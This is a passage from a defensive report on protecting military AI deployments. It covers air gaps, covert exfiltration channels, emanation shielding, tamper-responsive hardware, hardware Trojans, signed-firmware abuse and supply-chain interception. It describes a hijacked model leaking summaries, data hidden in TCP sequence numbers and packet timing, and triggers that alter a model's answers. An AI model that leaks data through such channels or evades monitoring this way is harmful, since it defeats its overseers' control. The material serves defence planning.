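A hijacked language model makes a slow leak more valuable, because the attacker can have the model read a thousand reports and send out only a summary. The key may also be as useful to an attacker as the weights themselves. If the cloud company keeps the encrypted weight file on an ordinary storage system, an attacker can copy it from there at full speed and then needs only the key from the isolated server. The army should therefore keep the encrypted file behind the same limit on outgoing data.

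### The 2008 infection of classified US networks

In October 2008, NSA analysts found malware on SIPRNet and JWICS, two US networks that carry secret and top-secret information respectively. Both were supposed to be separate from the internet. *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) reports that Pentagon officials considered this the most serious breach of their classified systems. Lynn (2010), then deputy defence secretary, wrote in *Defending a New Domain* that the breach began when someone inserted an infected flash drive into a military laptop in the Middle East.

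The malware, called Agent.btz, copied itself onto any drive plugged into an infected computer, and from there onto the next computer. Nakashima describes one likely origin, in which someone used a drive at an internet café in Afghanistan and then plugged it into a classified machine. Investigators collected thousands of drives but never identified the one that started the infection.

The air gap seems to have worked better at stopping data from getting out. Agent.btz needed instructions from a computer on the internet about which files to steal, and its attempts to contact that computer led to its discovery. Officials found no evidence that it got through or delivered any secrets. But in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010), an officer who took part in the clean-up said it was unclear how much information the malware had collected and whether any got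 out. Shachtman also reports that both networks had very thin connections to the internet, so the gap was not complete.

Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency, but some of the officers involved doubted it, partly because the malware was so simple. The security company Symantec had rated the malware's family as very low risk. The clean-up still took nearly 14 months. The general in charge of US Strategic Command said he had asked how many computers were on the network and couldn't get an answer in over a month. Malware that a state built for one particular network would presumably do better than Agent.btz, so RAND's estimate that the most capable states have a 60 to 80% chance of reaching an air-gapped network looks plausible.

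The Pentagon banned thumb drives from November 2008 until February 2010. Officers in the field objected because they used the drives to move combat imagery. The ban also made sense for outgoing data, because someone who carries out one 70-gigabyte memory stick a day moves an average of 6.5 megabits per second, about 1,300 times the 5-kilobit-per-second limit. In 2010, the US Army analyst Chelsea Manning gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents that she had copied from SIPRNet, a misuse that the air gap did not prevent.

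### Updates and administrators

An AI server probably needs more imports than the office computers of 2008. Its operators have to bring in security patches, GPU drivers, new models and lists of revoked keys. Each import could let malware in, but importing less often leaves known flaws open for longer.

To make each import safer, two people could download the same file in different places and compare the hashes. The army could then check the signature and scan the file on a separate computer before sending it through an inward diode. These steps catch a file that someone altered on the way, but not a malicious file signed by the supplier's compromised systems, because both people would download the same one.

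An air gap does not protect a system from its own administrators. In a commentary for Federal News Network, Anand Kashyap points out that an administrator with a console login can read what a model is processing even if the system has no internet connection. An attacker with a stolen password can do the same from any terminal on the isolated network. Kashyap recommends trusted execution environments, which his company, Fortanix, sells, but attacks like TEE.fail can defeat them if the administrator can also open the server. If the army lets a supplier's staff maintain the system remotely, the system no longer has an air gap.

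### Hidden channels

Malware can also send data out of an isolated computer without a network. For example, it might vary the processor's workload so that power consumption rises and falls in a pattern, which an accomplice measures further along the power line. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from MIRI, a non-profit institute that studies AI risk, surveys such channels. Radio emissions from the equipment are among the fastest. The table compares some of the others with the two network speeds above.

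| Route out | Speed per second | 70 GB of weights | List of 500 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network link | 10 gigabits | 56 seconds | Instant |
| Vibration through 6 cm of steel, with hidden devices | 17 megabits | 9 hours | A hundredth of a second |
| Ultrasound over 6 metres of air, with hidden devices | 180 kilobits | 36 days | 1 second |
| Network link with a strict limit | 5 kilobits | 3.5 years | 32 seconds |
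| Power line, using software alone | 1 kilobit | Almost 18 years | 160 seconds |

The faster hidden channels need special transmitters, which an attacker has to smuggle in and a search might find. The steel experiment used clean, flat surfaces and a coupling gel, so the speed in a real server room would probably be lower. Malware can use the power line without a special transmitter, but it would take far too long to send the weights.

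The defences follow from a formula for the maximum rate at which a channel can carry data, *C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*). *B* is the bandwidth (the range of frequencies available), *S* is the signal power and *N* is the noise power. A defender can weaken the signal with barriers and filters, or add noise. To limit a channel with a billion hertz of bandwidth to one kilobit per second, the defender has to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

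Filters alone are not enough to stop data leaking out through power lines. Commercial filters let through frequencies of up to several kilohertz, because blocking them would waste too much power. If 10 kilohertz gets through and the signal is as strong as the noise, each cable can carry 10 kilobits per second. In MIRI's example, a unit of eight racks has 64 power cables, which could together carry 640 kilobits per second, enough to steal the army's weights in ten days. Adding random noise that the defender's own sensors can subtract would cut each cable's capacity to tens of bits per second.

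MIRI estimates that the parts for all these defences cost $35,000 to $150,000 per unit, or at most about 0.5% of the cost of the racks. The estimate comes from a three-week study, leaves out guards and inspections, and still needs to be tested with a prototype. MIRI also had a different purpose, checking that a country keeps to a treaty on AI. Treaty inspectors can tolerate a leak of a few kilobits per second, because it is too slow to move a model and a cheating country loses everything if it is caught once. An army can't tolerate the same leak, because it may lose an encryption key in the first second and not catch the spy until a week later.

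### Recording everything that leaves

Cankaya and colleagues propose recording all traffic in and out of an AI data centre to check compliance with treaties. Devices on every outside cable compute a hash of each message and give only the hashes to an inspector, while the data centre's owner keeps the messages. If the inspector later asks for a message, the owner can't substitute another, because its hash would not match.

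Hashes don't reveal messages hidden in the technical parts of network traffic. For instance, each new connection under the internet's standard TCP protocol starts with a 32-bit number that looks random. Malware could leak a 256-bit key over eight connections by choosing these numbers. It could also send a message through tiny delays between packets. The proposed device replaces such numbers with random ones and changes the timing of packets before forwarding them. The owner and inspector generate the random numbers jointly, so neither can hide a message in them.

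An army could use the same device on its own network and would not need to hide the content from an inspector. With the traffic assumed above, a complete record would be less than 20 GB a day. If the connections are encrypted all the way into a confidential virtual machine, the army also has to store the keys, or it will record only ciphertext. Investigators could use the record to find misuse and, after a hijacking, to see what had left the site. The record would contain every question and answer in one place, so the army would have to guard it as carefully as the reports.

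## What do guarded buildings and tamper-resistant devices add?

An air gap doesn't stop an intruder who reaches the server and attaches one of the interposers that break trusted execution environments. Guarded buildings keep intruders away from the server. If someone reaches it anyway, tamper-resistant devices erase the secrets they store when that person tries to open them.

### Rooms that hold US intelligence secrets

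The United States handles its most sensitive intelligence in SCIFs, the sealed rooms in which CoreWeave and Leidos plan to run AI. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets one standard for all SCIFs in its directive *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), better known as ICD 705. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the building instructions.

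The standard wall is only three layers of plasterboard on metal or wooden studs, with sound-absorbing material in between. Whether a room needs more than this depends on whether staff lock the secrets in safes when they leave (closed storage) or leave them out (open storage). Nobody can lock a running server in a safe, so it presumably counts as open storage.

| Type of room in the US | Wall | Guards must arrive within |
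|---|---|---|
| Closed storage | Plasterboard | 15 minutes |
| Open storage, inside another secure layer such as a fenced compound | Plasterboard | 15 minutes |
| Open storage with no other layer | Plasterboard with steel mesh or plywood | 5 minutes |

Under the specification, reinforced walls at sites abroad should withstand a break-in for five minutes. A wall only delays an intruder until the guards come, and DDRop's interposer takes minutes to install. An intruder who cut through plasterboard quickly might finish installing it before the guards arrived, although the army would at least know from the alarm to open the server and inspect it. A vault, with walls of 20 centimetres of reinforced concrete or 6 millimetres of steel, would be a sensible choice for a server that holds valuable weights.

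Other rules guard against stealthier entry. A room has one main door, with a combination lock for when the room is empty and an access-control device for the working day. Emergency exits have alarms that are always on. Air ducts larger than about 620 square centimetres need steel bars, unless they are less than 15 centimetres across in one direction. Builders could also hide a device in a wall, so in foreign countries with a high technical threat, only Americans with top-secret clearances may do the finishing work that closes up the walls.

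Inside a SCIF, a compartmented area separates people who are cleared for a particular programme from those who are not. The army could put its racks in such an area and the analysts outside it, so that the analysts could use the model without coming near its memory sockets. None of this prevents an authorised analyst from misusing the model, because the guards let her through to her desk.

If the analysts work in another building, their traffic has to cross less secure ground. The army can encrypt the traffic. To avoid relying on an encryptor, it can instead run the cable through a protected distribution system, typically a hardened pipe that staff must keep inspecting for signs of drilling.

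### Signals that leave the room

A computer also leaks information without any malware. Every change in an electric current produces a weak radio wave, a processor switches currents billions of times a second, and the computer's cables act as antennas. The computer's power draw also varies with the work it is doing. As the load changes, coils and capacitors in the power supply vibrate slightly, making a sound that a microphone can pick up. Security agencies call such leaks compromising emanations, and they call the study and prevention of them TEMPEST.

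The analyst's screen is an easier target than the server. A screen redraws the same picture about 60 times a second, so an eavesdropper can collect 600 copies in ten seconds and average them. Averaging cancels most of the random noise and raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 600. Reconstructing 70 GB of weights from the server's radio emissions would be much harder, because thousands of wires switch at the same moment. An encryption key is again a more realistic target, especially because the server uses it repeatedly.

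Shielding is a layer of metal that reflects and absorbs the radio waves. Engineers measure it in decibels, and every 10 decibels cut the power that gets through by a factor of ten, so a 60-decibel shield lets through a millionth. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, so an eavesdropper who could pick up the unshielded server from 100 metres away would have to come within about 10 centimetres of the shielded one. Distance can partly replace shielding for the same reason. The 2021 specification requires radio shielding only where the signal would still be too strong at the edge of the area the site can inspect, so a large base can use less shielding than a city office.

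Openings are the weak point of a shielded room. A duct 15 centimetres wide needs no bars if a person can't fit through it, but radio waves above about 1 gigahertz pass through it easily. Builders cover such openings with metal honeycomb, whose tubes are a few millimetres wide, so that air can flow through but most radio waves are too long to pass. Metal pipes and cables can also pick up signals inside the room and carry them out. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center recommends grounding them or inserting a section that doesn't conduct. Optical fibre avoids the problem for data. A shielded rack applies the same methods to a single cabinet, which costs less than shielding a whole hall but leaves the screens and keyboards outside it exposed.

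Accounts differ on how much the American rules changed in 2025. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) describes the largest update in 15 years, which requires radio shielding in the walls, ceilings and doors of every SCIF and will force many existing rooms to be rebuilt over four to five years. The Security Industry Association (2026) describes a January 2025 memorandum requiring all SCIFs to meet ICD 705, which sounds more like a deadline for old rooms than a new standard. An army that rents space in a SCIF should check the room's shielding, since its accreditation may predate the change.

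Ordinary data centres are probably worse protected. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that the usual standards rarely require enough protection against emanations outside classified sites. One reason may be that nobody is clearly responsible for the subject. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Installation Design Oversight of Industry Sites* (2025) places it in a "grey space" between cyber security and physical security. The ministry now reserves the right to audit its suppliers' computer installations, including internal systems that only support a defence contract.

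### Devices that erase their own keys

Guards can't follow every piece of equipment, so some devices have built-in protection. Tamper evidence, such as a seal that tears, shows the owner that somebody has opened the device. A device with tamper response destroys the secrets inside it when it detects tampering.

The usual American yardstick is FIPS 140-3, NIST's standard for modules that hold encryption keys in unclassified government systems. It has four levels, and their physical requirements are roughly these:

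| Level | Physical protection | What a captor faces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts | Nothing special |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering | A seal to break |
| 3 | Strong casing; opening a cover or door erases the keys | A casing to get through without setting off the sensors |
| 4 | Sensors on all sides; any penetration erases the keys, and the module reacts to abnormal temperature and voltage | A module meant to survive without guards |

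Level 2 is useful in a data centre, where a technician can later find the broken seal, but useless on a captured vehicle, because the owner can no longer inspect the seal.

At Level 4, a typical module is enclosed in a mesh of very thin conductors set in hard resin. A battery-powered circuit constantly measures the mesh's resistance. If a drill cuts a conductor, the resistance changes and the circuit erases the master key. The module also monitors temperature, because very cold memory can keep its contents for a while after the power goes off.

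Erasing a key is much faster than erasing a model. Overwriting 70 GB of weights at 2 GB per second takes 35 seconds, and a captor can interrupt it by pulling out the drive. If the drive holds only encrypted weights, the module needs to erase just the 32-byte key, which takes a small fraction of a second. The captor then can't decrypt the weights unless another copy of the key is within reach.

The sensors also give false alarms. If each of 1,000 vehicles has one false alarm in ten years, about two vehicles a week will lose the use of their models. That is a nuisance in peacetime, but in combat a shell landing nearby might trigger the sensors and leave a vehicle without its model.

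### Why nobody seals a rack of GPUs

Hand-sized sealed modules have been routine for decades. They give off perhaps 10 or 20 watts of heat, which escapes through the resin and the metal case. A rack with 72 GPUs gives off well over 100 kilowatts. Removing 120 kilowatts with water that warms by 10 degrees requires a flow of almost 3 litres a second. The water pipes, thick power cables and bundles of network cable would all have to pass through the protective mesh. The mesh would have to cover around 9 square metres, more than 200 times the area needed for a small module, and pumps and coolant would shake it constantly.

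Repairs are an even bigger obstacle. Manufacturers cast small modules in resin because nobody intends to repair them. If each of the 72 GPUs fails once in ten years, technicians have to open the rack about seven times a year for the GPUs alone, and they also have to fix leaks and broken cables. Somebody must be able to switch off the sensors for each repair. That person becomes part of the trusted computing base, and an attacker can bribe or impersonate them.

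Data centres therefore usually seal only the key, in a small module. Once the module releases the key to the server, an attacker can target the key there by fitting an interposer to the server, without touching the module.

The leased server, with its single GPU, is easier to protect than a full rack. Its steel case could have angled baffles behind the air vents and lid switches that trigger erasure of the server's keys when somebody opens it, much like a Level 3 module. A false alarm would do little harm here, since the server could attest again and fetch a new key once a guard had checked it. A skilled team with unlimited time could still defeat such a case, but would have only minutes in a guarded room.

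### The spy plane on Hainan

Whoever captures equipment in the field can take as long as they like to examine it. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea with an American EP-3E, a Navy aircraft that intercepts radio and radar signals. The damaged aircraft landed on the Chinese island of Hainan with 24 crew members and a large amount of secret material. The U.S. Navy and NSA jointly reviewed the losses that summer. The government never declassified the full text of the review, but The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) published it from Edward Snowden's files.

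By the review's timeline, 29 minutes passed between the collision and the landing, and the crew stayed on board for about 26 minutes more. They spent part of that time preparing to bail out and then to come down at sea. The results of their efforts varied a great deal:

| Material | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 16 encryption devices | Erased the keys electronically | Keys unrecoverable |
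| Paper keys and codebooks | Threw most out of a hatch and tore up the rest by hand | China could probably piece the scraps together |
| Three laptops for analysing radar signals | Struck them with an axe and threw two out | One remained, probably with a readable drive |
| Portable computer for decoding military data signals | Threw it on the floor | Everything on it lost to China |
| Laptop with signal-analysis software | Stowed it undamaged | Everything on it lost to China, including source code |

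China later returned the last two machines with shattered drives. Laboratory tests showed that dropping the portable computer could not have caused the damage, and the investigators concluded that Chinese technicians had copied the drives first.

The crew had no shredder, and the axe was a blunt hatchet for cutting through bulkheads. Only one crew member had ever taken part in an in-flight destruction drill. They smashed screens and controls, which were easy to reach, and left the more sensitive signal processors intact. Someone used the metal box that held the keys as a hammer until it burst open and scattered them. Nobody told the officer in charge of the communications intercepts about the change of plan, so he still thought the plane would come down at sea and had secret papers packed into a cabinet to sink with it.

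According to CBS News, a censored Navy report released under freedom-of-information law found no fault with the crew. The joint review, however, rates the crew's protection of secrets as poor and says they had enough time to throw everything out, but it mainly blames their lack of training.

The crew also destroyed things they still needed. They threw out the pilots' emergency checklists with the classified papers. Cutting the power to a satellite radio wiped its frequencies, and the crew could report their landing only because one officer remembered the right frequency.

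The damage to American encryption was nevertheless low, because its designers had expected to lose equipment. The devices were of little use without their keys, which normally changed every day, and the military replaced all but one of the exposed keys within 15 hours. The exception was a worldwide key for authenticating GPS data, which had 250,000 users and took 11 days to replace. During that time, China could in theory have fed some of those users false positions. For the intelligence systems, however, the planners had assumed that a crew would destroy everything in time. The review rated the damage to battlefield signals intelligence as medium and recommended encryption and rapid overwriting of disks, so that secrets would be safe even if nobody destroyed the hardware.

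### AI models that an enemy can capture

An AI model on a drone or vehicle resembles the EP-3's laptops more than its encryption devices. The army can replace a key within hours, but an enemy who has copied a model keeps it. Whoever has the weights can test millions of inputs in a laboratory and find, say, a paint pattern that makes the model mistake a tank for a lorry. The pattern would work against every vehicle with the same model. Giving each vehicle its own encryption key doesn't help, because the decrypted weights are the same. Retraining might help, but it takes much longer than changing a key, and the new model may share some of the old one's weaknesses.

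The army should therefore assume that it will lose some vehicles when it decides what to load on them. The EP-3 carried almost a month of future keys and the personal details of intelligence staff who were not on board. A drone that looks for radar sites needs only a small model for that task, not the general 70-billion-parameter model or a store of intelligence reports.

A drone that never has to restart in flight can keep its key in memory that loses its contents without power. The ground crew loads the key just before launch, and a crash that cuts the power destroys it. If the drone lands intact with its battery working, the key and the decrypted weights are still there, so the tamper sensors have to cover the whole computer, not just the key module. A small drone's AI processor uses a few tens of watts at most and can fit inside a sealed case, so the equipment that most needs sealing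 is often the easiest to seal. An armoured vehicle with a server-sized GPU is harder to seal because it needs fans or liquid cooling and mechanics have to repair it.

No crew is on board to decide when to erase the key, so the drone needs a rule, such as erasing it after a set time without contact. If the limit is ten minutes, an enemy can disable the model by jamming the radio for eleven. A two-hour limit would give soldiers who reach the drone 20 minutes after it loses contact another 100 minutes to work on it while it runs. The army could set the limit just beyond the planned end of the flight and rely on the sealed case until then.

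Vehicles with a crew can be better protected by splitting the key between the vehicle and a token that the commander carries. The vehicle can then restart without contacting headquarters, and an abandoned vehicle is useless without the token. But the enemy may capture the commander as well, so the token should require a code and erase itself after a few wrong attempts. This protects against a thief, but a captor could still force the commander to reveal the code.

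The enemy can also use a captured unit to hijack a model at headquarters, by sending it false sightings while the unit is still logged in to the army's network. Headquarters has to cut the unit off as soon as anyone reports it missing. The EP-3's shared GPS key shows why each unit should have its own login, which lets the army block one vehicle without reconnecting all the others.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

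A guarded building can protect secrets and still fail to keep a service running. Early on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli strikes that had killed its supreme leader the day before, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026).

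Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) quotes a statement in which Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power. Water from the fire-suppression systems did further damage. Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, which are separate sites meant to fail independently. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three zones in the Emirates went offline. Core computing, storage and database services failed with them. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) lists banking and payments among the affected services. Some were still not working normally on 11 March.

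The Revolutionary Guards said they attacked the Bahrain site because it ran work for the US military, according to *Iranian drone strikes disrupt AWS data centers in UAE and Bahrain*, an unsigned account. The claim is at least plausible. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that American forces use Amazon's cloud for the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but the military hasn't disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations. The strikes affected banks and shops that used the same buildings, whether or not the claim was true. An army that leases commercial servers may make the other customers targets, and it depends on buildings that nobody designed to withstand an attack.

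Neither encryption nor the walls of a SCIF can keep a server running once it is on fire. Concrete and air defences give some protection, but cooling equipment and power lines usually remain outside. It is more dependable to have enough working servers at other sites. Suppose an army needs 12 servers and wants to keep working after losing any two sites. With three sites it needs 12 servers at each, for a total of 36, while with six sites it needs only 3 at each, for a total of 18. The sites must also be far apart, because the Emirates' zones could cope with separate accidents but not with an attack on several of them at once.

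Every extra site is another place where someone could steal the model. Encryption helps because the army can store encrypted copies of the weights at reserve sites in advance and release the key only when it needs them. The key broker then needs a backup in a different place, or one drone could make all the copies useless by destroying the broker.

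## Can the chips, the firmware and the maintenance staff be trusted?

Guards protect a server from the day it arrives, but they can't protect it from changes someone already made to a chip at the factory or to a circuit board in transit.

The army can check much of what it buys, but every check depends on a root of trust that it can't verify. It can confirm that NVIDIA signed the GPU's firmware, but it can't rule out that the circuit that checks signatures also accepts a second, secret key. An H100 has 80 billion transistors under many layers of metal, and testing the chip from outside helps little. If the circuit accepted any signature containing a particular 64-bit number, a tester who tried a billion numbers a second could take 585 years to find it.

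An attacker can exploit a military AI system's reliance on its chips, firmware and maintenance staff by altering a chip's design or manufacture, getting malicious firmware signed, intercepting equipment in transit, or working through staff with administrative access. A state could also own the manufacturer.

### Crypto AG

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020, the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

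The NSA could read the machines' messages without the machines sending their keys to anyone, because it had weakened the encryption methods. Its codebreakers could sometimes solve in seconds what might otherwise have taken months. Friendly governments got secure versions. According to the Post, at times in the 1980s the machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded.

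Some customers became suspicious. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina questioned the company, which sent an expert to Buenos Aires. He blamed an old voice scrambler and said the main machines were unbreakable, and Argentina went on buying them. The company dismissed one of its engineers after he fixed weaknesses in Syria's machines.

A modern army would be harder to fool in this way because it uses published ciphers such as AES. It can encrypt the same message with the same key on devices from two makers, and the results must match. But the random numbers from which a device makes its keys can't be checked like this, because they have no correct value. If one state builds a weakness into the random number generator, another can exploit it. In 2015, Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, found that intruders had tampered with the generator in its firewalls, which many cryptographers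 believe the NSA had designed with a backdoor. The intruders replaced one constant with their own, which let them decrypt traffic.

### Hidden circuits in the laboratory and in the field

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. It usually has a trigger, which keeps it dormant during testing, and a payload, which does the damage. On the leased server, the trigger could be a certain string of characters in a report, and the payload could be a change to the model's answers. An air gap wouldn't keep the trigger out if the attacker put it in a radio message that the army was likely to intercept and analyse. The air gap would make it much harder for the Trojan to send the model's weights to the attacker, so sabotage is more practical than theft.

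Laboratory work shows that such changes can be tiny. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues designed a Trojan for a random number generator like the one in Intel's processors. It adds no transistors and only changes the chemical treatment of a few existing ones, so the chip looks normal under an optical microscope. The generator's 128-bit keys would then have only about 4.3 billion possible values, as many as 32-bit keys, and an attacker who tried a billion a second could test them all in about four seconds. The researchers did not manufacture this chip, and others later showed that an electron microscope can reveal the change.

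In 2016, a team at the University of Michigan manufactured a chip containing a hardware Trojan called A2, which takes up roughly the space of a single logic gate. A2 uses a capacitor that gains a little charge whenever a particular wire switches. In normal use, the charge leaks away. An attacker's program switches the wire repeatedly until the capacitor is full, and the circuit then gives that program full control of the processor.

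There is much less evidence from the field. There is no publicly confirmed case of someone secretly adding a malicious circuit to a chip during manufacture. In 2018, Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had put tiny chips on server circuit boards made by the American company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the report, and nobody has publicly shown such a board.

Researchers have found undocumented functions in chips, though. In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods found a hidden way into a programmable chip used in military equipment. The maker described it as an internal test facility. In 2023, the security company Kaspersky reported that spies had used undocumented registers in Apple's chips to bypass the iPhone's memory protection. Apple had probably included the registers for testing, but they were as useful to the attackers as a Trojan would have been. So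 it is reasonable to ask NVIDIA about the 1,042 unexplained fields that researchers could read in an H100.

The lack of confirmed hardware Trojans is only weak evidence that none exist, because few organisations can look for one and an intelligence service that found one might keep quiet. A better reason to rank Trojans below the other dangers is that an attacker can usually get the same result more easily through firmware or people.

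### Who can get firmware signed?

To get malicious firmware onto the leased server's GPU, an attacker can steal NVIDIA's signing key, slip the code in before the company signs it, or force the company to sign. (AMD's microcode flaw gave attackers much the same power without any of these.)

In 2023, a ransomware gang published files stolen from the computer maker MSI. The security company Binarly found that they included signing keys for Intel Boot Guard, which checks the first firmware a computer runs. The keys affected 116 products. The chips in these machines permanently store a fingerprint of the key they accept, so MSI could not simply switch computers it had already sold to a new key.

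The Russian intruders who broke into the American software company SolarWinds used malware to swap a source file while the company's servers were building an update. SolarWinds then signed the update itself, so the intruders didn't need its signing key. About 18,000 customers, including several US government departments, installed the update before the discovery in December 2020. Attackers can also aim a signed update at particular victims. Malicious updates from the computer maker ASUS, discovered in 2019, reached hundreds of thousands of machines but targeted only about 600, which they recognised by their network addresses. An attacker could target the army's servers in the same way, and other customers would see nothing wrong.

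Governments can try to force a company to sign software for them. In 2016, the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to write and sign software that would remove the limit on passcode guesses for a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone, so the courts never settled whether the government could force Apple to comply. A secret order to a chip maker might never become public.

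The army can guard against some of this by approving each firmware version itself and having its key broker refuse all others. This fails if the GPU's maker cooperates with the attacker, because the maker also certifies the keys that sign the GPU's attestation reports. It could certify a key for a program that imitates a GPU.

### Interception in transit

An attacker who can't influence the manufacturer can tamper with equipment during delivery. An internal NSA document from 2010 describes how staff intercepted network equipment on its way to targets abroad, installed implants, repackaged it and sent it on. Glenn Greenwald published the document in 2014 from Edward Snowden's files. A photograph shows staff opening a Cisco box. Cisco later said it shipped some sensitive orders to addresses unconnected with the customer.

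Anonymous buying works on the same principle. Suppose a spy can alter five servers in a warehouse of 1,000. If the army picks ten at random on the day it buys them, the chance of getting at least one altered server is about 5%. If ten servers are shipped with the army's address on the boxes, the spy can alter servers that he knows are going to the army.

Inspection on arrival catches crude additions but may miss a part that someone has rebuilt to look normal. The pagers that Israel used against Hezbollah in September 2024 had explosives inside their batteries. According to Reuters, Hezbollah had put them through airport scanners and found nothing.

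### Microsoft's digital escorts

Maintenance staff can compromise a machine without a flaw or a stolen key, because their work gives them control of it. *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (Dudley and Burke, 2025) revealed in July 2025 that engineers in China were helping to maintain Microsoft's cloud systems for the US Defense Department. These systems held sensitive but unclassified data.

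The department requires people who handle such data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft therefore employed "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances, who entered commands that the foreign engineers gave them. The escorts often knew far less about the technology than the engineers they supervised. An engineer who had helped develop the system said that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious, the escorts would have no idea.

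The arrangement lasted about ten years. Microsoft says it told the government about it, but the company's security plan, which ProPublica obtained, mentions neither foreign engineers nor operations in China. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's own IT agency told Dudley and Burke that nobody seemed to know anything about the arrangement.

Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work within days. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a letter of concern to the company, an outside audit, and an investigation into whether the engineers had put anything into the code. The letter was milder than a "cure notice," which could have led to the end of contracts, according to ProPublica. New rules introduced in September ban staff based in China and require technically qualified escorts and a record of the maintenance that foreign engineers carry out, ProPublica reports. In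 December 2025, Congress wrote a ban into law that also covers people in Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Engineers in other countries may still be allowed access. Microsoft also used staff in India and the European Union. Hegseth wrote in July 2025 that foreign engineers from any country should never have access, but the department said in August that escorted foreigners "may be deemed an acceptable risk", depending partly on their country.

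There is no public evidence that any of the engineers stole data or planted code, but this is only modest reassurance because the Pentagon does not appear to have published the results of its investigation. If the old maintenance records were as thin as the new rules imply, investigators may be unable to rule out harm. Copying files would have been a misuse of legitimate access, and planting a backdoor would have prepared a hijacking. Experts told ProPublica that Chinese citizens can hardly refuse a direct request from their security services.

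### What can a buyer do?

No single remedy covers all four ways in.

| Remedy | Altered chip | Malicious signed firmware | Interception in transit | Maintenance staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted foundry | Covers manufacture, not design | No | No | No |
| Imaging a sample of chips | Covers changes to a whole batch | No | Rarely | No |
| Comparing two suppliers' machines | Can reveal tampering, not theft | Same | Same | Same, if the staff are separate |
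| Reproducible firmware | No | Yes, if the source code is clean | Can reveal swapped firmware | No |
| Vetting and monitoring | At the maker only | At the maker only | Covers couriers | Partly |

**Trusted foundries.** The United States has accredited chip factories for defence work since 2004, but they mostly make older types of chip. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes NVIDIA's AI chips. It produced the first Blackwell wafer in Arizona in October 2025, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging at that point. A trusted factory will also reproduce any flaws in the design it is given. The army can benefit more from using trusted factories for the small, simple chips in its key modules and encryptors than for AI chips.

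**Imaging.** In 2023, Endres Puschner and colleagues compared electron microscope images of four chips with the original design files, which they had altered in 40 places. They found 37 of the changes. The three they missed were all on the chip with the smallest features (28 nanometres). They also had about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million cells, the standard building blocks of a chip. At that rate, a chip with ten billion cells would produce over three million false alarms. An H100's features are also much smaller than 28 nanometres, and the army would need NVIDIA's design files. Imaging destroys the chip, so the army could check only a sample. Examining one chip can reveal a change that affects the whole batch, but if an attacker alters one GPU in 100 and the army examines five, it has a 5% chance of picking the altered one.

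**Diverse suppliers.** The army could rerun some questions on another company's hardware and compare the results. If a Trojan corrupts ten answers and the army repeats a random 10% of all questions, it has a 65% chance of catching at least one corrupted answer. If it repeats only 1%, the chance is under 10%. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so small discrepancies would be normal, and the army would need to decide how large a difference suggests tampering. A second supplier also increases the risk of a leak, since either machine could leak the reports.

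**Reproducible firmware.** With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same file, bit for bit. If two organisations had built SolarWinds' update from clean source code on separate computers, a mismatch between the files would have exposed the malware. Intel has published the source code of its TDX module and AMD much of the firmware behind SEV-SNP, but most GPU firmware remains closed. Open-source projects can also be compromised. In 2024, a volunteer who had spent over two years gaining the trust of the xz project, a widely used compression tool, turned out to have hidden a backdoor in its releases. A Microsoft engineer found it after noticing that his logins took half a second too long.

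Requiring a second signature would help when the firmware's source code is secret. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed Caliptra, an open design for a chip's root of trust, which can require the owner's signature on firmware as well as the maker's. Someone who stole the maker's key would still need the army's signature to load new firmware. The army would still have to trust the circuit that checks both signatures.

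**Vetting and monitoring.** A clearance investigation looks at a person's past, and Snowden had a top-secret clearance when he copied the NSA's files. The NSA responded by requiring two people for certain administrative work. Microsoft's escorts were also a two-person control, and they show its main weakness, which is that it fails when the second person doesn't understand what the first is doing. The army should let administrators in only for a specific task, have a qualified colleague approve the commands beforehand, and keep the record where the administrators can't change it.

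Even the Pentagon struggles with simpler controls. MeriTalk's *DOD IG Flags Advana Interface Control Weaknesses, Raising Data Accuracy Issues* describes a 2026 audit of Advana, the department's central data platform. Of 29 users with privileged access, 26 had received it without accurate and complete request forms, and the department had no effective process for monitoring who used the platform. It rejected 10 of the auditors' 12 recommendations.

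### Rules on where components come from

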